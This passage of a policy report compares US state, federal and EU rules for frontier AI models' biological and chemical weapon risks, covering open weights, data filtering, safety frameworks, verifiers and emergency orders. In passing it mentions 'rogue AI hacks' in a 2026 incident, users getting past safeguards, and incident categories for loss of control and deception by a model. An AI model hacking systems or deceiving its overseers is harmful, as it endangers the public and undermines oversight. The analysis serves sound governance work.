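The effect of such a rule depends on how far open models trail closed ones. The November 2025 update estimated the gap at less than a year and shrinking. The IAPS report puts China's AI sector, the source of many leading open models, seven to eight months behind the American frontier. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a narrowing gap between the two countries.

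These estimates concern general ability, and the gap in biology could be different. If it were the same, an open equivalent of Claude Mythos 5, which was released in June 2026, would appear in early 2027. The gap in biology could be wider, because models trained on another model's answers tend to lose specialised knowledge. The gpt-oss result is a direct comparison in biology, but it is more than a year old. CAISI could measure the current gap by giving the best open and closed models the same biology tests, with safeguards removed from both.

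American law can bind American developers, companies that rent out computing power, and websites that distribute weights in the United States, but it cannot easily make a company in China test its models. No country can retrieve released weights from every private computer. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate because developers need them to train models, and publishing a model's weights does not give everyone access to the chips.

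The US government has so far preferred milder measures. In November 2026 Reuters reported that officials were considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Disclosure might change which models businesses buy, but it would not stop an attacker from downloading the same models.

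Foreign open models weaken the case for restricting American open releases but do not eliminate it. If a Chinese open model already gives the same help with a weapon, releasing an American one adds little danger. But if the American model offers more help, publishing it gives that extra ability to everyone, including foreign developers who can build on it. A ban that applied only to models more dangerous than those already public would still have some effect, although that effect would shrink each time a foreign developer openly released a more capable model.

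Li (2026) reported in July, in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, that China, too, was weighing controls on model weights and training data. It may want to protect Chinese technology, but a government that controls the export of weights could also check them for biological dangers. A pandemic would also harm the country that published the model, so China has a reason to cooperate even while it competes.

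### Filtering as a way out

If developers could filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, they could publish the model and keep most of the benefits of openness. Filtering is the safeguard most likely to keep working after a model is published. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that filtering outperformed safeguards added after training by more than tenfold in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.

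Maiwald and colleagues found that the computing needed to undo a filter is cheap, but *Deep Ignorance* suggests that collecting the data could take tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert effort. That is a serious obstacle for a novice working alone, but much less of one for a skilled group, which could then publish the restored model for others.

Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it later. A filtered model with web access can still read and explain a scientific paper. Much of the uplift in the trial by Zhang and colleagues seemed to come from this kind of help, so filtering may remove less of the danger than tests of memory indicate. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also far smaller than frontier models, which may be better at working out what the filter removed.

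For general-purpose models, filtering therefore partly solves the problem. It makes misuse harder without much loss of ordinary ability, so developers who would refuse to keep their weights private might still agree to it. Filtering helps less for biological design tools, because much of the data it removes is public and retraining is cheap. A law could make filtering a condition of publishing the most capable models, and require the worst-case test to include both retraining and access to scientific papers. If a model still gave dangerous help in that test, its developer would have to keep the weights on its own servers and protect them to the required security level.

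## Laws that require developers to publish and follow a safety plan

Most binding rules passed so far let developers choose their own precautions. Developers must write and publish a safety framework, and the authorities can penalise them for breaking it. California, New York and Illinois have such laws. The European Union's AI Act relies on similar documents but also requires developers to reduce the risk itself.

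| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations, whatever their revenue |
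| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is such a risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Main enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new state office | European Commission |

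### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, including by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. It must also explain what safeguards the company then applies, how it reviews them before release, and how it uses outside assessors. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

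By the day it releases a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, which it can do in a system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models.

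These duties address some of the lapses after the Seoul commitments, when Google published a model card late and OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 did not need a system card. SB 53 sets a deadline for publication and uses training compute to decide which models are covered. It exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company could still call an early release an experiment, but that claim would be hard to defend for a product open to everyone.

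The duty to report incidents is much weaker. A theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If a developer discovered that a customer had got past its safeguards and obtained serious help with a biological weapon, SB 53 would not normally require a report until the weapon had hurt someone, when the warning would be of little use. According to a California Legislature analysis, late changes to the bill narrowed some incident categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

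SB 53 did not cover the 2026 hack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, the law's first major test, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, considers that a mistake. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation anyway and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions compliance with "California laws" in general, so this may not be an SB 53 case. But even if OpenAI had no incident to report, the state could still fine it under SB 53 for breaking its own framework or for making misleading statements about its safeguards.

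Only the Attorney General can sue for these fines, and only large developers are liable for them. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. ARI adds that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, the Attorney General's suspicions and tips from employees. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Late changes to the bill removed contractors from this protection, although developers often hire outsiders for red-teaming.

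*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, defends the law's basic design as a compromise between legislating too early and too late. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design the precautions and disclose evidence that can inform later laws, and public bodies check their claims. But the report also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

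### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, signed in March 2026, brought it close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

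The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the gap for stolen weights. A developer has less time to report than in California, because the 72 hours start once it has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. The bill has no section protecting whistleblowers.

The more important difference is that New York will have a standing regulator. An office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will receive the reports and can make rules. It could, for example, require developers to send it their frameworks or give more information after an incident. Developers will fund the office, and the department will set each one's share. In California, by contrast, state agencies can mostly only recommend that the legislature make changes.

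A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. This requirement resembles a licence but is much weaker, because the statement identifies the company's owners and contacts but does not cover the safety of its models.

New York has had little time to prepare. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened registration on November 10, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Enforcement cannot begin before January 1, 2027, when the Illinois law also takes effect.

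### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act imposes four main duties on developers of models with systemic risk, its term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Developers must evaluate the model, including by red-teaming it, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model adequately secure. The Act does not specify how much testing or mitigation is enough.

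The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into steps. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes them in detail. For CBRN risks, a company that has signed the Code must do the following:

1. Write a safety framework and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, within five business days of completing it.
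2. Work out scenarios in which the model contributes to harm, then test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, with a safety margin in case tests miss an ability or safeguards fail.
4. Continue development or release only if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards, and then assess it again.
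5. Send the AI Office a report on the model before release, and afterwards monitor its use and give independent evaluators free access, including to versions with minimal safeguards.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company might write to meet these requirements. Its hypothetical developer runs quick tests each time effective training compute doubles and, with some exceptions, fully reassesses its most capable model at least every six months. The developer always assesses CBRN risk, including the risk of accidents, which the American definitions probably don't cover. The Code also makes a theft of weights reportable in itself, within five days.

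Signing the Code is voluntary because it is only one way to show compliance with the Act. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies still have the same legal duties, which the Code explains. A company that does not follow the Code has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more requests for information.

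The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, recall a model and impose fines. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but kept the August 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models.

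The Commission has had these powers for only four months, and large cases take much longer. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, it opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. It is therefore too early to judge how strictly the Commission will enforce the duties on CBRN risk.

### A lax plan, faithfully followed

Suppose a developer's framework requires CBRN safeguards only if a model would give someone with a science degree a more than 50% chance of making a weapon capable of mass casualties. The Carnegie Endowment's example of such a threshold was 10%. The developer estimates that its new model would give such a person a 30% chance. It publishes its threshold and its estimate, and releases the model without the CBRN safeguards.

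In California the developer has probably complied. It described its threshold, followed its framework and made no false statement. The Attorney General could argue that a document allowing a 30% chance does not meet SB 53's definition of a framework, which is protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". But this is a weak basis for a lawsuit, because the act only requires the developer to describe its approach and sets no minimum. The result would probably be the same in New York. The new office can demand more reporting, but it is unclear whether it can set a threshold.

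A developer can also relax a strict threshold later. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause. The act required at most a published justification, and no official had to approve the change.

The developer would have a much harder case to make in the EU. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe risk tiers or the safeguards for each, so the developer can still choose its own threshold first. But it has to justify that choice, and its underlying duty is to mitigate the risk, not only to follow a plan. The Commission could conclude that a release without safeguards fails to mitigate the risk, and then order safeguards or a recall. The Code's weakness is that it gives no figure for acceptable CBRN risk. A threshold of 15% would be harder to challenge than one of 50%, and much depends on whether the AI Office has the staff and confidence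 to overrule a developer's experts.

The difference also affects what officials can see. An American developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 requires the developer to keep the unredacted version for five years but does not require it to send that version to the state. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full framework, including any details withheld from the public.

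The American approach can reward lax plans. A company that takes nine of the ten precautions it promised has broken the law, while a competitor can comply by promising and taking only five. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend promising less. The prospect of public criticism discourages this, because few companies would want to publish a 50% threshold, but a company can avoid both the criticism and the fine by wording its plan vaguely.

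The fines are also small compared with the cost of precautions. In the earlier example of two competing developers, a company with a careless rival would skip $10 million of precautions unless the expected penalty was larger. Even if the authorities caught every breach, the fines would exceed that sum only after eleven proven violations in California or five in New York. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is about 26 minutes of revenue. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be $600 million. A finding that a company had lied about a weapons risk could cost it far more than the fine in lost customers and lawsuits, but that prospect would not deter a developer that is openly lax.

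Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing frontier AI and found only "partial or vague alignment". SB 53 has the modest stated aim of creating more transparency, and it acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The state laws are binding, but they chiefly require honesty and consistency, so they do not meet the demand for mandatory safeguards against CBRN misuse. The EU's AI Act comes closer, provided the Commission is willing to reject an inadequate plan.

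### Should a federal law displace the state laws?

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the common elements of the three state laws as a national standard and then override the state laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that four measures, including a safety framework, already recur in American and international rules. It also observes that the stricter state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

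The usual argument for replacing state laws with a federal one is that a single standard would cost less. The saving would be modest now, because a developer can use the same framework in California and New York and meet both states' deadlines by sending every incident report within 72 hours. California can also accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule. The argument is stronger for future state laws. If twenty states each required a different biological test costing $500,000, a developer would pay $10 million per model for results that mostly overlapped. Federal rules also have an advantage for CBRN risks, because the federal government has the classified knowledge of weapons that a good test may need.

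The main danger is timing, because Congress can displace state laws at once, while the federal tests and auditors meant to replace them could take years to create, as Khan warns. Suppose Congress ended the state laws on the day it passed its own, and CAISI then needed two years to develop its tests. A developer that abandoned its safety framework during those two years might break no law. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the corresponding federal duty applies.

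A national standard could also entrench the problem of lax plans. ARI opposes using SB 53 as the federal model because the law lacks verification. If Congress copied it and barred states from going further, only Congress could correct that weakness. The FRONTIER Act would partly answer this objection by adding outside verification, but it would similarly bar states from imposing new duties. OpenAI's proposal would displace state rules on "the same frontier safety risks", and Khan expects years of litigation over that phrase unless Congress defines it precisely.

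Attempts to remove state laws without a federal replacement have not succeeded so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, as the National Law Review noted. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue a state, but it cannot repeal the state's law. A full federal replacement also has opponents. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, called the June draft of the Great American AI Act the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

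Congress could instead set a minimum and let states require more, as it does in much of pollution law. Developers would then face extra costs only in states with stricter rules. Congress could make an exception for CBRN testing and require a single federal test, because duplicate tests waste money and the best information is classified. States could still demand better security, faster incident reports or higher fines.

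## Licences, outside verification and the power to block a release

The state laws largely let each developer decide whether its own precautions are good enough. Several bills in Congress would give part of that decision to somebody else. Under a licensing system, a developer cannot release a model until an authority approves it, while under a veto system the release goes ahead unless the authority objects. When officials are overworked, licensing delays releases and a veto system lets models through unexamined. Other bills rely on independent verification, in which an outside body judges the precautions, or on emergency powers to stop a model.

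None of the bills described here has become law. Any that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

### A government review before release

The fullest plan for official review of CBRN and cyber risks is U.S. Senate bill S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The four senators behind the April 2024 framework introduced it that December with Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and added radiological weapons to the framework's list. It lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended and its lead sponsor, Mitt Romney, left the Senate.

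The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary. It would have covered general-purpose models and specialised models for biology, chemistry or nuclear work if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the developer's revenue. That threshold would have excluded most biological design tools.

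Some duties would have begun during training. The office was to set standards for red-teaming and other ways of reducing CBRN and cyber risks, including how developers select training data. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was to develop or identify standards for protecting model weights. Developers would have had to meet both sets of standards and report how they did so. Owners of very large data centres would also have had to report their locations, which would have helped officials identify where someone could train a covered model.

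The review before release had five steps:

1. The developer tests the model using an evaluation that the office has designed, and sends in the results with written notice that it plans to release the model.
2. The Under Secretary may open a review, and must finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice.
3. Reviewers compare the results with a standard rubric and decide whether the safeguards are sufficient.
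4. If they are not, the Under Secretary may prohibit the release, and must notify the developer within five days and explain the decision.
5. The developer may submit new material for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each has a 90-day limit.

Under the bill, the evaluation measures uplift against what a person could do without any covered frontier model. A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous rival model above the compute threshold, though it might be able to under the FRONTIER Act's definition of risk.

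This system is not a veto, because no clause expressly forbids a developer from releasing a model during the review. The bill lets the Commerce Department issue regulations on timing, which might have imposed a waiting period. Without one, a developer could file its notice and publish the weights on the same day, and no later decision could retrieve them.

The penalties have a similar weakness. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, while other violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. A developer that never filed a notice would risk only the fines, because officials would not have prohibited its model. This would give a company with something to hide a reason not to file.

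### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would leave most of the judging to private assessors. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office, announced the bill's introduction on July 23. The bill was still in committee in September, and its sponsors announced an updated version in November. The details below come from the July text.

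The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for large developers' safety frameworks. These requirements might prevent a company from adopting a lax plan, for instance by ruling out a threshold as high as a 50% chance of success for a would-be weapon-maker, but it is uncertain whether the bill allows them to be that strict. The bill mostly requires a framework to explain how the developer makes its decisions, so a company could argue that the Under Secretary can dictate which subjects the plan covers but not how strict it is.

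Large developers would also need an annual audit. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the company or be paid based on the audit's findings. But the auditor would check only whether the company had followed its own framework, however lax.

For the very large developers, the bill adds licensed "independent verification organizations", which judge whether the plan and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only internally. They can request unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, a verifier must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the company cannot soften it first. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier has another seven days to judge whether that response is adequate.

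No clause directly requires the developer to follow the recommendations. A developer that fails to file a response can be fined $1 million a day, but one that replied on time and said it planned to do very little would apparently have complied. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close this gap. Without such rules, an unfavourable report would have its effect mainly through publicity, since the developer must publish a redacted copy, and by alerting officials who can issue emergency orders.

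Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, still called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date", in reactions that Capitol Releases collected. The coalition letter that ARI published in September went further, demanding that the government, not AI companies, set the safety standards and that states remain free to add their own.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

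Verifiers would apply an unusual standard. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. If *B* is the expected yearly benefit, *p* the yearly chance of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place and *H* the harm it would do, the model passes when

*B* > *p* × *H*

A model with expected benefits of $30 billion a year and a 2% yearly chance of contributing to an attack that does $1 trillion of damage would pass the test, because its expected harm is $20 billion a year. If a classifier costing $10 million a year halved the chance of an attack, it would avert $10 billion of expected harm a year, a thousand times its cost. Yet the developer could leave it out because the model already passes. The test also allows a higher chance of an attack for more useful models. If the benefits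 doubled to $60 billion a year, the highest acceptable chance would rise from 3% a year to 6%.

American product liability law often applies the better test of whether a safer design was reasonably available. The AI equivalent would require every safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. Congress could add this as a second condition and keep the first.

The bill also leaves open what to compare the benefits with. If customers could get $28 billion of the $30 billion from the company's previous model, the new one adds only $2 billion and should fail. A developer would naturally count the whole $30 billion. It would also prefer a low estimate of the risk. Putting the chance of an attack at 0.01% would cut the expected harm from $20 billion to $100 million, and this would be hard to prove wrong because the evidence on uplift does not rule out either figure.

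Even so, a test that ignored benefits would encourage too much caution. Under S. 5616, officials would have considered only whether the developer had sufficiently reduced the risks, with no instruction to count a model's value to medicine. An official who would be blamed for an attack but not credited for a cure would have little reason to approve a doubtful model.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply to developers of every size. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem.

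A company would have ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it by making new findings. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day and, if wilful, up to ten years in prison.

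An order would normally cover altered copies of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order through fine-tuning or distillation.

Much depends on the word "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of mass harm. Read literally, this means the risk has to be close, even though the attack may be years away. A model that could help any of its users make a biological weapon would then present an imminent risk as soon as it was about to go on sale, even if no attacker had appeared.

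Developers' lawyers would object that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, and that Congress must have meant harm that is near. If courts agreed, officials could rarely use the power against biological risks, because they would seldom know of a plot in advance. A sentence in the bill confirming that no specific plot is necessary would settle the question.

### The other federal bills

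Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill in July, S. 5061, that would give the government early access to models. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, the bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board based at NIST and require developers to register frontier models. Developers would also have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) the weights and technical details at least 21 days before release. Companies that failed to comply would be fined at least $100,000 for every day the model remained available. The bill was part of a package that would impose the first federal mandate for access before release, according to *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding.

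The text published by Senator Warner's office (2026) defines frontier models by their capabilities, in words close to those of Biden's executive order but without a minimum size. It could therefore cover a small biological design tool that the FRONTIER Act would miss. But like any definition based on capability alone, it could reward companies for avoiding testing.

Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create a safety board and require access 45 days before release. On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Warner has promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

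Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has been negotiating a different bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. They had published no text by mid-September, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) sets out terms known from Senate aides. These include a power to block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and a duty of care, meaning a general legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking such steps.

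A duty of care would keep up with changing technology, because the law would not name particular safeguards. The developer would choose its precautions, and an official or a judge would decide whether they were reasonable. But "reasonable" may come to mean whatever most companies already do. If no developer secured its weights against organised criminals, a court might hesitate to call any one of them careless. Standards from a public body would give judges a benchmark other than industry practice.

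*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the negotiators' bill as the most likely vehicle for action in 2026, despite disputes over how far it should go. By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

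Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the testing job to the Energy Department, whose laboratories already design and maintain nuclear weapons. Their bill, S. 2938, would give the department 90 days from enactment to set up a mandatory programme that tests the most powerful systems for dangerous behaviour, and would fine companies that refused to cooperate at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill went to Cruz's committee in September 2025. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation.

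The House "kill switch" bill of July 2026 would give the government a shutdown power closer to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders than to a routine review.

### One failed test under three bills

Suppose a very large developer plans to launch a model on July 1. On June 1, its own testers find that, even with safeguards, the model gives novices serious help with a biological weapon. The company does not want to delay the launch. The table assumes each bill is fully in force.

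| | S. 5616 | FRONTIER Act | Warner's July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the problem before launch | The review office, from the test results the developer must submit | The verifier, if it asks; then officials, if the verifier warns them | The NSA, if its own tests of the model reveal it |
| Who can stop the launch | The Under Secretary | The Secretary of Commerce if the risk is imminent, or a court if the launch would breach the developer's framework | Nobody, under the access duty alone |
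| Appeal | A second review, or the Secretary of Commerce | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then federal court | None needed, since there is no order |

Under S. 5616, the result would depend on timing. If the developer files its notice on June 1 and the office accepts it that day, the decision is not due until August 30. Unless the office decides unusually fast or has imposed a waiting period, the model launches two months before that deadline. A later prohibition might force the company to take it off its servers, although lawyers could argue that the office may block only new releases.

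Under the FRONTIER Act, the failed test is not itself reportable as a critical safety incident, a category which covers theft of weights, actual harm, loss of control, and certain kinds of deception by a model. The company must give its verifier any information the verifier reasonably requests, but nothing expressly requires the company to volunteer a bad result. If the verifier finds out on June 8 and judges the risk imminent, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary, who could issue an order well before July 1. The attorney general could also seek an injunction if the company's own framework forbids the launch.

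The outcome would be worse if the developer were one tier smaller, because it would have no verifier and its annual audit might be months away. Outsiders might first learn of the result from the transparency report, which the developer can publish on launch day. An employee could warn the government sooner, but *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill omits the whistleblower protections in its sponsors' earlier draft.

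Under Warner's July bill, the NSA would receive the model by June 10, so it would not have to rely on the company's account of it. The 45-day rule in Warner's other bill would bring that date forward to May 17, two weeks before the company's own test failed. The NSA specialises in codes and hacking, so it would need biologists from other agencies. If they found the same problem, the access duty would give them no power to act on it.

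Early access is the most reliable way for officials to learn of a danger, and S. 5616 gives the clearest power to stop a release. A stronger law could combine the two and add the hearing and court review in the FRONTIER Act.

### Does the government have enough experts?

Some critics doubt that officials could judge frontier models well. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complains that the bill creates the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions, although the holder must write several sets of complex rules. The bill also authorises no money for the office. Developers would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of the registration system.

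S. 5616 dealt with this better. It authorised $50 million and up to 50 posts outside the normal civil service rules on hiring and pay. It also required eight agencies, including the NSA and the Energy Department, to each lend the office at least one employee for a year. If developers released ten covered models a year and each review took the full 90 days, the office would be reviewing two or three at a time, with about 20 of the specially hired staff for each.

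The bill also counted anyone who fine-tuned a covered model as a developer. If a popular open-weight model passed the compute threshold, thousands of small companies might have to run the government's test and send in a notice. Reviews were optional, so the office could ignore most notices, but it would need a quick way to spot the few that mattered.

Private verifiers can hire specialists more easily than a government department can, but the government still needs its own expertise. Officials have to decide which verifiers deserve a licence and whether a warning justifies blocking the release of a product worth billions of dollars.

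### Capture, and what aviation can teach

Regulators can adopt an industry's view of its problems, especially if they depend on the industry for information and future jobs. Aviation shows how this can happen even under strict licensing. A new airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf, partly because they know the aircraft best.

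Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congressional investigators found that the FAA's delegated certification system had serious failings and that FAA officials had not fully understood the flight-control software involved. Requiring FAA approval had not guaranteed an independent judgement. But the FAA still had the power to ground the aircraft, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

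The comparison with aviation fails in several respects. Aircraft standards draw on a century of accidents, but nobody has a record of AI-assisted CBRN attacks from which to set a pass mark. That is a reason to keep the first standards cautious and provisional. Aircraft engineers design against weather and worn parts, whereas attackers search for new ways around a safeguard. Regulators can ground an aircraft but cannot recall published weights, which argues for stricter control before release than aviation needs.

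### Verifiers chosen and paid by developers

The FRONTIER Act requires each very large developer to hire its own verifier. If about five companies are in this tier, as the Canary Institute estimates, losing one client could cost a verifier a large part of its income, and everyone involved would know which verifiers were lenient.

There is good evidence that it matters how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random to a randomly selected group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment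 changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

The FRONTIER Act has some of these protections. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary can order a fresh assessment to check an earlier one. A verifier can lose its licence if the models it approves turn out to be inadequately protected. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers are independent in practice. These terms are stronger than those of the September accord, under which each company's auditor reports to the company's board.

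But the bill lets developers choose their verifiers, sets no fine for verifiers that mislead the government, and shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since insurers might all refuse to cover a small organisation for a mass-casualty attack. Still, a careless verifier would have little to fear except losing its licence, probably after the damage is done. Congress could have the Under Secretary assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. This would remove most of the incentive to please developers, but it would also give officials another power that they could misuse.

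### Political abuse

A government that can block a model can threaten to do so for the wrong reasons, such as to punish a critic or help a favoured competitor. This worry exists even without a new law. In August 2026, Senator Warner and four other Democratic senators sent a letter criticising the Trump administration's unpredictable oversight, its "haphazard responses" to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and its opaque standards for judging a model's risk to national security (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

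A statute can reduce this danger by replacing informal pressure with a procedure. The FRONTIER Act would require even the president to follow its procedure for emergency orders, and would require the Secretary to notify Congress of each order within three days. S. 5616 has fewer protections. The only appeals it lists are within the Commerce Department, though developers could probably still sue under general administrative law.

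The FRONTIER Act leaves a sizeable opening for abuse because courts cannot normally review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. A Secretary who wanted to hurt a company could block its launch for up to 45 days and let the order expire without a judge examining the evidence. The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, but one might be enough to hurt the company if a rival launched a similar model in the meantime. Allowing a judge to review the evidence privately within a week or two would protect developers without exposing anything useful to an attacker.

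### Delay

Under S. 5616, a developer that was refused, asked for a second review and then appealed could wait about nine months for a final answer. Anthropic released three versions of its Mythos model between June and November 2026, so even a single 90-day review could take longer than the time between versions.

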